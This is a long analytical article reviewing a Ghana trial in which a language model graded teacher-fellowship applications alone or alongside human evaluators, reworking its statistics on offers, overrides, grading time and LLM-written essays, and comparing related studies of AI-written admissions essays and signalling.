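Attendance is a bigger complication. Applicants had to attend to get an offer, so if 71% of the model's top group got offers, at least 71% of them attended, compared with 52% of everyone it advanced. Higher attendance must therefore explain part of the gain. The model may give high grades to more motivated people, which the organisation would care about, or these applicants may just have been free that day. With about 20 people in each top-10 group, two no-shows change the offer rate by 10 points.

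A different test uses the scores from the assessment day. Among attendees, the correlation between application grades and assessment grades was 0.07 in the human-only group and 0.35 in the AI-only group. The human-only correlation is at a disadvantage because the evaluators' cut-off removed the bottom 41% of applicants and the model's only the bottom 7%. There is a standard correction for this restricted range:

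corrected r = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the grades among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those who advanced. If totals follow a bell curve, u is about 1.55 for the evaluators and 1.15 for the model. The corrected correlations are then 0.11 for the evaluators and 0.39 for the model, so the restricted range explains very little of the gap.

The small samples are a more serious problem. The 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation is −0.20 to 0.33 in the group with 55 attendees and 0.15 to 0.52 in the group with 84. A test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10.

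Awuah and colleagues also use both sets of grades to predict the assessment scores of all 247 attendees:

assessment score = a + b × evaluator's total + c × model's total

This is a better test because it compares the two graders on the same people. A cut-off also distorts these slopes much less than it distorts a correlation, as long as the relationship is roughly linear.

| | Evaluator's total, b (standard error) | Model's total, c (standard error) | p-value for b = c |
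|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 0.36 (0.24) | 0.78 (0.28) | 0.36 |
| With controls | 0.65 (0.31) | 0.95 (0.34) | 0.60 |

The model's coefficient is larger in both rows, by 114% and 46%, but neither difference is close to significant. With controls, the evaluator's total still predicts the assessment score after accounting for the model's total. Evaluators seem to notice something in the essays that the model's total doesn't capture, and choosing applicants by a simple average of the two totals might have selected better people than using either total alone. None of the regimes averaged the totals, including the AI-assisted one, which did not significantly increase offers.

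The evaluator's coefficient nearly doubles when the researchers add the controls, which include an adjustment for each evaluator's harshness. The evaluators' weakness may therefore be partly due to some of them grading more harshly than others. An organisation could reduce this problem without AI, for example by comparing each applicant with others graded by the same person.

### Semantic signal

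Awuah and colleagues have another argument for the model's grades, which doesn't use the assessment day at all. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then compare every pair of answers to the same question using cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two lists point in the same direction. What they call the semantic signal is roughly

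semantic signal = similarity of answers with the same grade − similarity of answers with different grades

measured in standard deviations, after adjusting for the question and the grades themselves. The idea is that if a grade means something, answers with that grade should have something in common.

The signal was 0.045 for human-only grades and 0.451 for AI-only grades. For the question about what applicants would do as alumni, it was 0.86 for the model and slightly below zero for the evaluators, meaning that answers the evaluators graded the same were no more alike than answers they graded differently. The evaluators came close to the model only on the core beliefs question, where the signal was 0.31 for them and 0.43 for the model.

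This is good evidence that the model graded similar texts similarly, but not that the grades were right. A grader who gave a 5 to every leadership answer about farming and a 1 to every answer about football would produce a very large semantic signal and useless grades. Conversely, an applicant who organised a blood drive and one who organised a choir may both deserve a 4, even though their answers have little in common.

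The comparison also favours the model for two reasons unrelated to choosing teachers. A language model produced the grades and a related kind of model produced the embeddings, so both may respond to the same features of a text. The AI-only grades also all come from one grader, while the human-only grades come from perhaps a dozen. If some of those people grade more harshly than others, similar answers will get different grades even when each person is consistent.

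The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard program that combines many decision trees, to predict grades from the embeddings. It predicted 58% of the model's grades correctly and 51% of the evaluators', which they take as further evidence of a stronger signal in the model's grades. But the model gave 51% of the answers in the test sample a 4, so always guessing 4 would be right 51% of the time. For the evaluators, always guessing 3 would be right only 40% of the time. The random forest therefore improved on the simplest guess by 7 percentage points for the model and 11 for the evaluators, which if anything suggests a stronger signal in the evaluators' grades.

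### Comparing the graders at the same selection rate

If the model's totals roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 22 would have advanced about 59% of the AI-only group, the same share that the evaluators advanced. The organisation invited everyone who scored 22 or more, so their outcomes are all known. The researchers would only need to count the offers these applicants received and divide by 175.

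The paper doesn't give this number, but its other results suggest a range. About 42% of everyone the model advanced got an offer, as did about 49% of its top 50. If the rate declines steadily down the ranking, the rate for the top 59% should be between the two. The offer rate for the whole group would then be 25–29%, which is 4 to 9 points above the human-only rate instead of 18. The standard error of such a comparison would be over 4 points, so the trial could barely detect a 9-point gap and would probably miss a 4-point one.

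The researchers could also compare the two sets of grades within the AI-only group. Evaluators graded all 175 of these applications without help, and the model advanced 162 of them regardless of the evaluators' grades. The assessment day therefore provides scores for many people whom evaluators would have rejected, which selective labels usually hide. If those people scored as well as the others, the evaluators' grades were poor predictors of performance, but if they scored clearly worse, the grades were informative and the model's advantage came mainly from its low threshold for advancing applicants.

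This would remove the problem of different applicants and almost all of the problem of different cut-offs. But only 84 people in the group attended, and evaluators would probably have rejected about 34 of them, so the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference in pass rates only if it were about 25 percentage points or more.

### What the extra interviews cost

For every 100 applicants, AI-only grading led to 33 more invitations, 20 more people at the assessment day and 11 more hires than human-only grading. Only one or two more people attended and failed. The organisation assessed 1.8 people per hire under AI-only grading and 1.9 under human-only grading, so by this measure the extra interviews were not wasteful.

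This result depended on most people passing the assessment day. Awuah and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ where it costs more to interview a weak candidate. With a stricter pass mark, more of the extra interviews would end in rejection.

AI-only grading may not save staff time either. Evaluators without AI help spent about 170 seconds on each answer, or 17 minutes on each application, so the model saves about 28 hours of reading per 100 applicants. But the organisation has to assess 20 more people. If each extra assessment takes more than about 1.4 hours of staff time, total workload goes up. This seems quite likely because the assessment lasts a full day, though it depends on how many candidates each assessor can watch at once.

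The value of the extra hires also depends on how many places there are. At the AI-only hiring rate, the 697 applicants would produce about 183 fellows, more than the largest usual cohort of 150. At the human-only rate, they would produce about 104. An organisation with 150 places would therefore gain a lot from AI-only grading, while one with 100 could already fill them with human-only grading. For the smaller organisation, the additional interviews would be worthwhile only if they helped it choose better teachers.

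## The Ghana trial: what happened when evaluators saw the model's grade

When the model's grade differed from their own, evaluators usually kept their own. Applicants in the AI-assisted group got far fewer offers than those in the AI-only group and slightly more than those in the human-only group, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers think evaluators distrusted good advice, but several other explanations fit the data about as well.

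### How often evaluators followed the model

Evaluators graded 1,968 answers with the model's help, and their initial grade differed from the model's on 1,265 of them. Awuah and colleagues report that evaluators overrode the model in 80.6% of these disagreements and revised their own grade in 28.5%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers fall into both groups.

Suppose an evaluator gives an answer about the organisation's core beliefs a 1 because it names none of them, then sees that the model gave it a 4. On rereading the answer, the evaluator notices an indirect reference to one belief and changes the grade to a 2. This is both an override and a revision, with a weight on advice of (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.33. The evaluator counts the same as one who kept the 1 in the override rate, and the same as one who adopted the 4 in the revision rate.

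The overlap between the two rates shows how the 1,265 disagreements ended:

| What the evaluator did | Answers (approximate) | Share | Override | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the initial grade | 905 | 71.5% | Yes | No |
| Changed it, but not to the model's grade | 115 | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Adopted the model's grade | 245 | 19.4% | No | Yes |

When evaluators revised their grades, they adopted the model's grade about two thirds of the time. This is partly because most of the grades in dispute differed by a single point, which left no room for compromise. The average revision was a little over one point.

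Evaluators were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one:

| | Model's grade was higher | Model's grade was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements | 85% | 15% |
| Evaluator revised | 23% | 62% |
| Evaluator adopted the model's grade | 13% | 55% |
| Average movement ÷ average gap | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The last row gives a rough weight on advice, assuming that the gaps in the assisted group were like those in the whole trial. Across all disagreements it is about 0.23, so evaluators moved a little less than a quarter of the way toward the model's grade.

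Evaluators agreed with the model 36% of the time before they saw its grade and 47.7% afterwards, slightly more than the 44% agreement between two evaluators. Their average grade hardly changed, moving from 0.68 to 0.62 points below the model's, because upward and downward revisions partly cancelled out.

Evaluators also relied on the model less as they gained experience. On essays that a detection tool did not classify as LLM-written, they overrode the model in 71% of disagreements during the first third of the applications they graded and in about 83% during the last third. Their revision rate fell from 37% to about 24%, although this drop is no longer statistically significant once the researchers add controls.

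### Offers and hires with assistance

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-only | Effect of assistance compared with human-only, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% | +6.0 (3.9) |
| Attended the assessment day | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% | +5.0 (4.0) |
| Got an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% | +4.9 (3.8) |
| Hired | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% | +1.9 (3.3) |

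All four effects are positive, but none is statistically significant. The 95% interval for offers runs from −2.5 to +12.3 points, so assistance may have lowered the offer rate slightly or raised it by as much as 60% in relative terms.

Some summaries of the trial omit this uncertainty. The VoxDev article correctly describes the improvement as not statistically significant. It then presents the result as a challenge to the belief that a human in the loop necessarily improves decisions, which is fair because of the word "necessarily". Awuah and co-authors go further in the study's other abstract and write that assistance doesn't improve outcomes, which the trial was too small to establish.

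AI assistance seems to have had a similar effect to AI-only grading, but a much smaller one. With controls, it raised the average total by 0.74 points, which is 17% of the 4.21-point increase from AI-only grading. The paper reports the 0.74 points as a 54% increase, but it is 4% of the human-only average. The effect of assistance was 20% of the AI-only effect for advancing, 28% for offers and 17% for hires. These ratios are very imprecise, but they are about what we should expect if evaluators moved their grades only a little towards the model's and nothing else changed.

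### Whether assistance wasted the model's advantage

The AI-assisted group did clearly worse than the AI-only group. Its offer rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower with controls (p = 0.004), and its hiring rate was 9 points lower (p = 0.024). *AI for Social Good*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, says that the automated tool screened teachers more effectively than either human-only or AI-assisted grading. This is true of offers and hires, but "more effectively" also suggests that the model was better at picking people, and most of the gap has another cause.

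The share of applicants who advanced was 40% higher in the AI-only group than in the assisted group. Among those who advanced, 42% got an offer under AI-only grading and 38% under assisted grading. Using the same logarithmic split as before, the difference in how many people advanced accounts for 78% of the gap in offers, and what happened afterwards accounts for 22%. If the organisation had lowered the cut-off for the assisted group so that 92.6% of it advanced too, and the extra people had done as well as the others, about 35% of the group would have received an offer, much closer to the 39% in the AI-only group.

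The comparison of top candidates removes the effect of the cut-off:

| Applicants compared | Assisted minus human-only, in points (standard error) | AI-only minus assisted, in points | p-value for AI-only against assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | +8.2 (7.9) | 9.2 | 0.258 |
| Top 30 | +11.4 (11.0) | 14.0 | 0.186 |
| Top 10 | +28.1 (17.0) | 9.4 | 0.504 |

The assisted group falls between the other two each time and doesn't differ significantly from either. This weakens the claim that evaluators wasted the model's ability to rank applicants. But it doesn't show that they ranked applicants as well as the model did, because the 95% interval for the difference in the top 50 runs from about 7 points in the assisted group's favour to 25 points in the model's.

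The table also favors the assisted group, because that group was nearly twice as large. Its top 50 are the best 15% of 328 applicants, while the AI-only group's top 50 are the best 29% of 175. An equally selective comparison would match the AI-only top 50 with the assisted top 94. If evaluators' grades were informative, including those extra applicants would lower the assisted offer rate and widen the gap.

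The correlation between application grades and assessment grades does not depend on group size in this way. It was 0.07 for human-only grading, 0.16 for assisted grading and 0.35 for AI-only grading. With 108 attendees in the assisted group and 84 in the AI-only group, the difference between 0.16 and 0.35 has a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence that the model ranks applicants better. The trial shows much more clearly that assisted evaluators stayed nearly as strict as unassisted ones, and that the organisation made fewer offers as a result.

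A more direct test would check whether revisions made grades more accurate. Every assisted attendee has a total from before the evaluator saw the model's grades, a total from afterwards and an assessment score. If the second total predicts the assessment score better than the first, evaluators used the advice well, even if they rarely used it. Awuah and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Higher grades before the advice arrived

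The average total was 18.53 in the assisted group and 17.69 in the human-only group, a difference of 0.84 points. It would be natural to assume that evaluators raised their grades after seeing the model's higher ones, but that accounts for less than half of it:

revisions: 6 × (3.089 − 3.024) = 0.39

higher initial grades: 6 × 3.024 − 17.69 = 0.45

Here 3.024 and 3.089 are the average initial and final grades per answer in the assisted group, and each application has six answers. The 0.45 points come from grades that evaluators gave before they saw the model's grade for that answer.

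The 0.39 points are almost certainly an effect of the model. They come from changes to grades for the same answers, so differences between applicants can't explain them. The chance to look again on the second screen probably doesn't explain them either, because evaluators changed only 10 of the roughly 700 grades that matched the model's.

The source of the 0.45 points is harder to identify, but it could be chance. The human-only group contains only about half of the applications that evaluators graded without help. Using all 369 of those as the comparison group shrinks the gap in initial grades to 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.31. A gap of that size would arise fairly often even if assistance had no effect on initial grades.

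However, the assisted applicants don't seem to have been any stronger. The model's average total was only 0.04 points higher for them. To adjust for differences between the groups, we can compare how far evaluators' grades were below the model's in each. They were 0.742 points lower per answer without help and 0.680 lower with help, before evaluators saw the model's grade. This difference would be about two standard errors if all the answers were independent, but the same evaluator grades all six answers in an application. With a correlation of just 0.1 between those six, it drops to 1.6 standard errors.

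The other possibility is anticipation, which the researchers said in their AEA RCT Registry entry they planned to check for. Evaluators may have graded borderline answers more leniently because they expected a second opinion, or because they had seen the model's generous grades for the applicant's earlier answers.

Breaking down the gap in initial grades by question could distinguish the two kinds of anticipation. The gap should start small and grow towards the sixth question if evaluators were copying the model's lenient grading within an application, but it should be there from the first question if they were relaxed about borderline answers because they expected help. The trial has the data for this, though the paper doesn't report the breakdown.

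If anticipation is the explanation, revisions account for only about half of the model's effect on grades, so the revision rate understates its influence. An evaluator who never changed an initial grade might still be following the model's standards.

### Grading time

The researchers seem to have expected assistance to save time. In the power calculations in the AEA RCT Registry, they assumed that grading an answer would take 120 seconds without help, 100 seconds with the model's grade and 90 seconds with a grade and a rationale, though these numbers were illustrative.

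In the trial, assistance made grading slower. Evaluators took an average of 170 seconds per answer without help. With help, they took 160 seconds to enter the initial grade and another 33 seconds on the screen with the model's grade. In the regressions, evaluators with help spent about 10% less time before the initial grade, or 14% less with controls, but their total time was 13–17% higher. Based on the average times, assistance adds almost four hours of work for every 100 applications, whereas AI-only grading saves about 28.

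Evaluators spent most of the extra time on answers where the two grades differed. Assistance increased the total time on these answers by about 21%, compared with about 2% when the grades matched, which is not statistically significant. Awuah and colleagues report 26% for answers where the grades differed, but this includes the additional time that evaluators spent on such answers even without help, presumably because those answers were harder to grade.

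So evaluators spent some time on the model's grade. Awuah and colleagues suggest that they partly reread the essay and reconsidered, which seems likely, and then usually decided that they had been right. Those 33 seconds were worthwhile only if the revisions improved the grades.

### Why evaluators kept their own grades

Awuah and colleagues attribute the overrides to algorithm aversion, an idea they take from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and two co-authors, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their other abstract, Awuah and colleagues add that evaluators thought the model couldn't distinguish between signals of teacher quality. The fall in reliance over time and the more frequent overrides on LLM-written essays are both consistent with this.

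Evaluators in Ghana didn't know how applicants did on the assessment day, so they saw the model disagree with them but never saw it make a mistake. They also spent less time on their first reading when they knew they would get the model's help, which suggests they thought the help had some value. And when the model's grade was lower than their own, they adopted it more than half the time, though someone who distrusts algorithms in general should ignore the low grades too.

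People don't always resist AI advice about hiring. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes research in which recruiters did almost the opposite of the Ghana evaluators. So the Ghana evaluators' resistance may be due to this particular model or to how the trial presented its grades.

The model graded answers 0.7 points higher than evaluators did on average, and anyone who graded a few dozen applications with its help could have noticed. An evaluator could correct for this by subtracting 0.7 from each of the model's grades. If the evaluator has given a 3 and the model gives a 4, the corrected grade is 3.3, so the evaluator should stay at 3 even if they trust the corrected grade completely. If the model gives a 2, the corrected grade is 1.3, and there is a strong case for going down. The same asymmetry appears in the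 data.

If such an evaluator averaged their own grade with the corrected one and rounded to the nearest whole number, they would override the model in about 87% of disagreements, given the gaps between grades in the trial. The real evaluators overrode it in 80.6%. That rate is very weak evidence of aversion, since an evaluator who gave both grades equal weight would override the model more often. The revision rate is better evidence that evaluators underused the advice, because the hypothetical evaluator would revise their grade in about 45% of disagreements and the real ones did so in 28.5%.

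Correcting for leniency may have been a mistake for the organisation, since the applicants whom evaluators would have rejected seem to have done about as well as the others on the assessment day. But evaluators had no way of knowing that. In the VoxDev article, Yanagizawa-Drott argues that AI systems should help people learn through feedback loops, which are common in sports coaching but rare in most professions. Telling evaluators each year how the applicants they nearly rejected had done might change their grades more than showing them the model's grades.

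Evaluators may also have felt committed to their first grade, which they had to write down before they saw the model's. This would explain why they left 71.5% of disputed grades unchanged, but not why they were much more willing to revise a grade when the model was stricter, unless lowering a grade feels like catching an error and raising one feels like giving in.

Alternatively, evaluators may have had good reason to disagree with the model. On the perseverance question, for example, the rubric requires more than one serious challenge for a 4. Evaluators initially gave a 3 to about 31% of these answers where the model gave a 4. An evaluator who has read an answer twice and found only one challenge should keep the 3, regardless of the model's grade. Judging from the published grades, assistance raised agreement by only about 9 percentage points on this question, compared with about 18 on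 the question of why the applicant wants to be a fellow, where the criteria leave more room for interpretation. Without a reference grade, nobody can tell whether the evaluators or the model counted the challenges correctly.

The trial would have needed more groups to separate these explanations. One group could have seen the same grades but been told they came from a colleague. This would have tested for algorithm aversion, because people who distrust only machines should follow a colleague more. A second group could have seen the model's grades with its average leniency subtracted, to test whether generosity was the problem. A third could have seen the model's grades before giving their own initial grades, to test for commitment. With only 10 to 15 evaluators, the organisation could hardly have run all three tests at once.

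## When applicants write with a language model

Many applicants in Ghana wrote their answers with a language model, and evaluators may have held this against them. Awuah and colleagues think these answers were a central reason AI-assisted grading was less successful than AI-only grading, but the evidence for this is mixed.

### How common LLM-written essays were in Ghana

The researchers ran every answer through Pangram Text, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. They counted an answer as LLM-written only if this probability was at least 0.99. To check for false alarms, they tested the detector on essays from spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. About 96% of those essays scored below 0.01 and none scored above 0.44, so none would have been wrongly counted as LLM-written.

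The detector flagged 45% of the answers in the trial and would have flagged 50% with a threshold of 0.9. Nobody knows how many LLM-written answers it missed, and it may well have missed those that applicants drafted with ChatGPT and then rewrote.

About 60% of applicants had at least one flagged answer. The researchers call a whole application LLM-written if the average probability over its six answers is at least 0.99, and 32% met that threshold. Another 28% had flagged answers but a lower average. The researchers count these as "other" applicants when comparing whole applications, so about four in ten "other" applications also contain LLM-written text.

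Flagged answers were about 40 words longer than the rest and harder to read. They were also 55% less likely to contain specific information, such as the applicant's university.

Applicants chose whether to use a language model. Those who did were more likely to apply late and less likely to have applied before, had a personal referral or completed national service. Any of these differences could be related to how good or how motivated an applicant is, so a gap between LLM-written and other applications does not measure the effect of using a language model.

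### Higher grades from both graders

LLM-written answers received higher grades than other answers, by 0.30 points in the evaluators' initial grades and 0.48 points in the model's. Evaluators gave a 4 or 5 to 45% of LLM-written answers and 26% of the others, while the model gave one to 81% and 57%, respectively. Over six answers, the difference adds up to about 1.8 points from an evaluator and 2.9 from the model, which is a lot when the cut-off is 18.

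Awuah and colleagues write that evaluators discount LLM-written essays. By this they mean that evaluators score these essays higher than others, but by a smaller margin than the model does. This is a penalty only if the model's margin is the right one. Awuah and colleagues suggest that it is, because the model sticks to the grading criteria. However, the model's longer rubric rewards clear communication and organisation, which the evaluators' rubric doesn't mention. The evaluators may have been right, and the model may have given too much credit for good prose.

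The evaluators' premium also shrank as they gained experience, from about the size of the model's to roughly half that. The researchers think that evaluators learned to recognise LLM-written text and became sceptical of it, but nobody asked the evaluators which answers they thought were LLM-written. They may instead have become stricter about examples, which the rubric requires for many of the higher grades and which generic answers tend to lack.

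### Overrides and rationales

When evaluators' grades differed from the model's, they overrode the model on about 86% of LLM-written answers and 77% of the others. They revised their own grade in 23% of disagreements on LLM-written answers and 31% of those on the others. With controls, the gaps are 7 and 6 percentage points, and both remain significant.

Evaluators' revision rate was 8 percentage points lower for LLM-written answers than for other answers, and the model's higher grades explain only a little of this gap. Evaluators were less willing to raise a grade than to lower one, and the model gave the higher grade in 89% of disagreements over LLM-written answers, compared with 85% for other answers. Given how often evaluators revised in each direction, that difference would lower the revision rate for LLM-written answers by only about 1.5 points.

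Overrides became more common with experience on LLM-written answers too, though less steadily:

| Part of the evaluator's grading | Override rate in disagreements, other answers | Override rate in disagreements, LLM-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 71% | 77% |
| Middle third | 76% | 90% |
| Last third | 83% | 88% |

When the evaluator and the model initially disagreed, the gap in override rates was widest in the middle and ended about where it started. Awuah and colleagues report that the gap grew, which is true of the override rate over all answers, including those where the two agreed from the start. That gap rose from 3 to 13 points, although the change is significant only at the 10% level. Since the gap within disagreements did not grow, the evaluators' initial grades must have moved further from the model's on LLM-written answers, which is different from becoming less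 willing to take its advice.

Evaluators were more likely to follow the model when they saw its rationale, but only on answers that were not LLM-written. Most of the difference in override rates between LLM-written and other answers comes from the applications with rationales.

Awuah and colleagues speculate that evaluators who recognised an LLM-written answer ignored the rationale because it made it obvious that the model did not consider who had written the essay. Another possibility is that a rationale is more convincing when it can cite concrete facts, and LLM-written answers contain fewer of them. A lottery decided which applications came with a rationale, so the effect on each kind of answer is causal. It is still unknown why the effects differ and whether evaluators who followed the model more gave better grades.

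### Offers by type of application

| Application | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | 19.7% of 61 | 16.2% of 99 | 43.4% of 60 |
| Other | 21.1% of 133 | 29.3% of 229 | 36.6% of 115 |

Applicants wrote their essays before the lottery assigned them to a regime, so comparisons along each row are randomised, but those down a column are not.

AI-only grading produced more offers than human-only grading for both LLM-written applications and the others. Its lead over AI-assisted grading was 27 points for LLM-written applications (p < 0.001) and 7 points for the others (p = 0.18). These leads differ by 20 points, with a standard error of about 9, which is fairly good evidence that the gap between AI-only and AI-assisted grading was larger for LLM-written applications.

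Awuah and colleagues conclude that outcomes were worse because evaluators didn't follow the model's advice on LLM-written applications. That can't easily explain the whole gap. At the AI-only offer rate, 43 of the 99 LLM-written applications in the assisted group would have led to an offer, but only 16 did. To account for that difference, evaluators would have had to reject 27 people who would have attended the assessment day and passed.

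But they rejected only 34% of assisted applications, which would be about 33 of these 99. The true number is probably lower, because they gave higher final grades to LLM-written answers than to others. It is hard to believe that at least 27 of 33 rejected applicants would have received an offer when 43% of LLM users in the AI-only group did. Chance differences in who attended and who passed probably explain some of the gap.

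The AI-only column also gives the best evidence on whether applicants who used a language model were weaker candidates, and it shows no sign that they were. The grading model advanced 93% of this group, so selective labels hardly matter. LLM users received offers more often than other applicants, by 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 8.

### Admissions officers and LLM-written essays

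Applicants with LLM-written essays did worse at a US master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to the programme from 2020 to 2025. Applicants submit five essays, and since 2023 they have had to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI.

Many applicants used a language model anyway. The researchers counted an essay as LLM-written if GPTZero, another commercial detector, classified it as "AI written" with high confidence. The share of applicants with at least one such essay was 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025 it was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 0.8% of applicants. The estimates depend on the detector and the definition. The 2025 share is 46% with Pangram, and 76% with GPTZero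 if "mixed" texts and less confident verdicts are also counted.

In 2023 and 2024, each LLM-written essay went with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission. To separate the essays from the rest of the application, the researchers used a method called double machine learning. One program predicts how many LLM-written essays an applicant submitted (D) from about 400 other characteristics, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters. A second program predicts from the same characteristics whether the applicant got in (Y). The estimate then uses only what the predictions D̂ and Ŷ missed:

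effect per essay = Σ (Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) ÷ Σ (Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ)²

The effect is negative if applicants with more LLM-written essays than expected got in less often than expected. With these adjustments, it shrinks to −1.5 points per essay (standard error 0.6), or about −3.5 points for a typical user with 2.3 such essays. Also adjusting for essay quality increases the penalty to 2.6 points per essay, because LLM-written essays were better on average, which hid part of the penalty. The authors caution that this adjustment can itself cause bias, because using a language model changes the quality.

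These estimates still assume that the application files contain everything that matters. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the programme had seen their results and overhauled its admissions process.

The programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so officers could penalise LLM use only if they noticed it. To test whether officers could recognise LLM-written essays, the researchers recruited five admissions officers and selected 100 essays from 2023 and 2024 that answered the same question. GPTZero had classified half of them as LLM-written. The researchers matched each of these with a human-written essay from an applicant with a similar profile, so that officers couldn't rely only on differences in applicant strength.

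Each officer read the essays in random order and rated them on two six-point scales. One went from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", and the other compared the essay's quality with that of essays the officer had read in past admissions rounds. Four officers rated all 100 essays and the fifth rated 60, for a total of 460 ratings.

The officers were better than chance at spotting LLM-written essays, with an AUC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75), where chance is 0.5. If we pick one LLM-written and one human-written essay at random, the LLM-written one gets the higher AI rating about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2 on the AI scale, so the others must have done somewhat better than the average suggests. The essays were labelled as LLM-written or human-written using GPTZero, so an officer who correctly recognised an LLM-written text that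 GPTZero missed would be counted as wrong.

Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up the scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI" was associated with a rating 0.13 points lower, or 0.11 points lower after adjusting for measured quality, GPTZero's classification, the officer and the applicant's characteristics. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about half a point. With suspicion held constant, whether an LLM had actually written the essay made no detectable difference (−0.03, standard error 0.10). A suspected applicant who wrote the essay without AI would therefore seem to lose as many points as one who used ChatGPT.

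The experiment can't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings, because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. An officer might find an essay dull and conclude that a machine wrote it. Adjusting for essay quality helps, but a language model produced the quality measure, and its correlation with the officers' average ratings is only 0.70. A stronger design would show the same essay to different officers and tell a random half of them that an LLM wrote it.

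A medical school study found no clear penalty of this kind, but its data are compatible with a fairly large one. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) used GPTZero to estimate the probability that a person wrote each essay. This probability was below one half for 12.3% of personal statements in 2023–24, up from 2.7% before ChatGPT. It did not significantly predict interviews or acceptance. The odds of an interview were an estimated 1.6 times as high for an essay that GPTZero rated entirely human as for one it rated entirely machine-made, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 3.02.

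### When generated text destroys a signal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how well the effort put into writing signalled a good worker on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Before language models, workers who tailored their proposals to the job had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. After language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting whether workers would complete the job successfully. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

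The loss also affects people who write their own letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool and found that the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' past reviews instead, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work.

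Generated text doesn't always make applications less informative, though. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model the quality of an application as

quality = effort + expertise + boost from the language model + noise

The evaluator sees only the quality and wants to know the expertise. Everyone in the model chooses the same effort, so effort doesn't help to tell applicants apart. The evaluator's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)V, where V is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between quality and expertise. It follows from the equation that

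without a language model: ρ² = V ÷ (V + N)

with a language model: ρ² = (V + C)² ÷ [V(V + B + 2C + N)]

N is the variance of the noise, B is the variance of the boost, and C is the covariance between boost and expertise. C is positive if the language model helps experts more than novices, and negative if it helps novices more. With V = N = 1 and B = 2, the errors are:

| Situation | Average squared error |
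|---|---|
| No language model | 0.50 |
| Novices gain more (C = −0.5) | 0.92 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise (C = 0) | 0.75 |
| Experts gain somewhat more (C = 0.5) | 0.55 |
| Experts gain much more (C = 1) | 0.33 |

A boost that varies between applicants but is unrelated to their expertise makes screening worse because it adds noise. An equal boost for everyone would do no harm, because the evaluator could subtract it. In this example, language models improve screening only if C is above about 0.62.

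Cowgill and co-authors tested the theory with 343 writers and 801 evaluators in 2023. Each writer wrote one pitch in a field where they had experience and one in a field where they had none, then revised both with ChatGPT. Half of the writers applied for jobs in data science or consulting, and the other half pitched start-ups to investors. Evaluators with experience in the field judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. The evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

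ChatGPT made the pitches better and more similar, and Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4–9%. That range comes from the logarithm of the squared error and from evaluators' uncertainty. The squared error itself rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance, so the average loss of accuracy may be very small. Evaluators were also willing to pay 6–9% more for further information, such as a background check.

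ChatGPT seems to have improved screening for writers from countries where English is not the main language, with errors about 16% lower on the logarithmic measure. Experts in this group gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, perhaps because they knew their field's vocabulary and could tell when the text was wrong.

Nobody has estimated C for the applicants in Ghana. It could well be positive for some questions and negative for others. A language model can help an applicant who really led a team describe that experience clearly, but it can also give every applicant the same good answer to a question like "What makes an excellent education?"

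### Bias or sound inference

An evaluator who marks down LLM-written essays is making a sound inference if, among applicants with equally good essays, those who used a language model do worse later:

average outcome (same grade, LLM-written) < average outcome (same grade, other)

The score reduction should also be no larger than this gap justifies. A larger reduction is bias, unless the programme is penalising applicants for breaking a rule, as the master's programme could reasonably do.

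The Freelancer.com results support the inference about effort, since a well-tailored proposal no longer shows that the writer spent time on it. The results from the master's programme also provide some support. Adjusting for the rest of the application removed about four fifths of the raw gap in admissions, so people with LLM-written essays tended to have other characteristics that made admission less likely. Graders who see only the essays could learn something from LLM use, although some of what they learn may reflect characteristics the programme doesn't want to count, such as nationality. Officers who have the whole file already know about the weaker grades or references, so marking down the essay for the same reason would count them twice.

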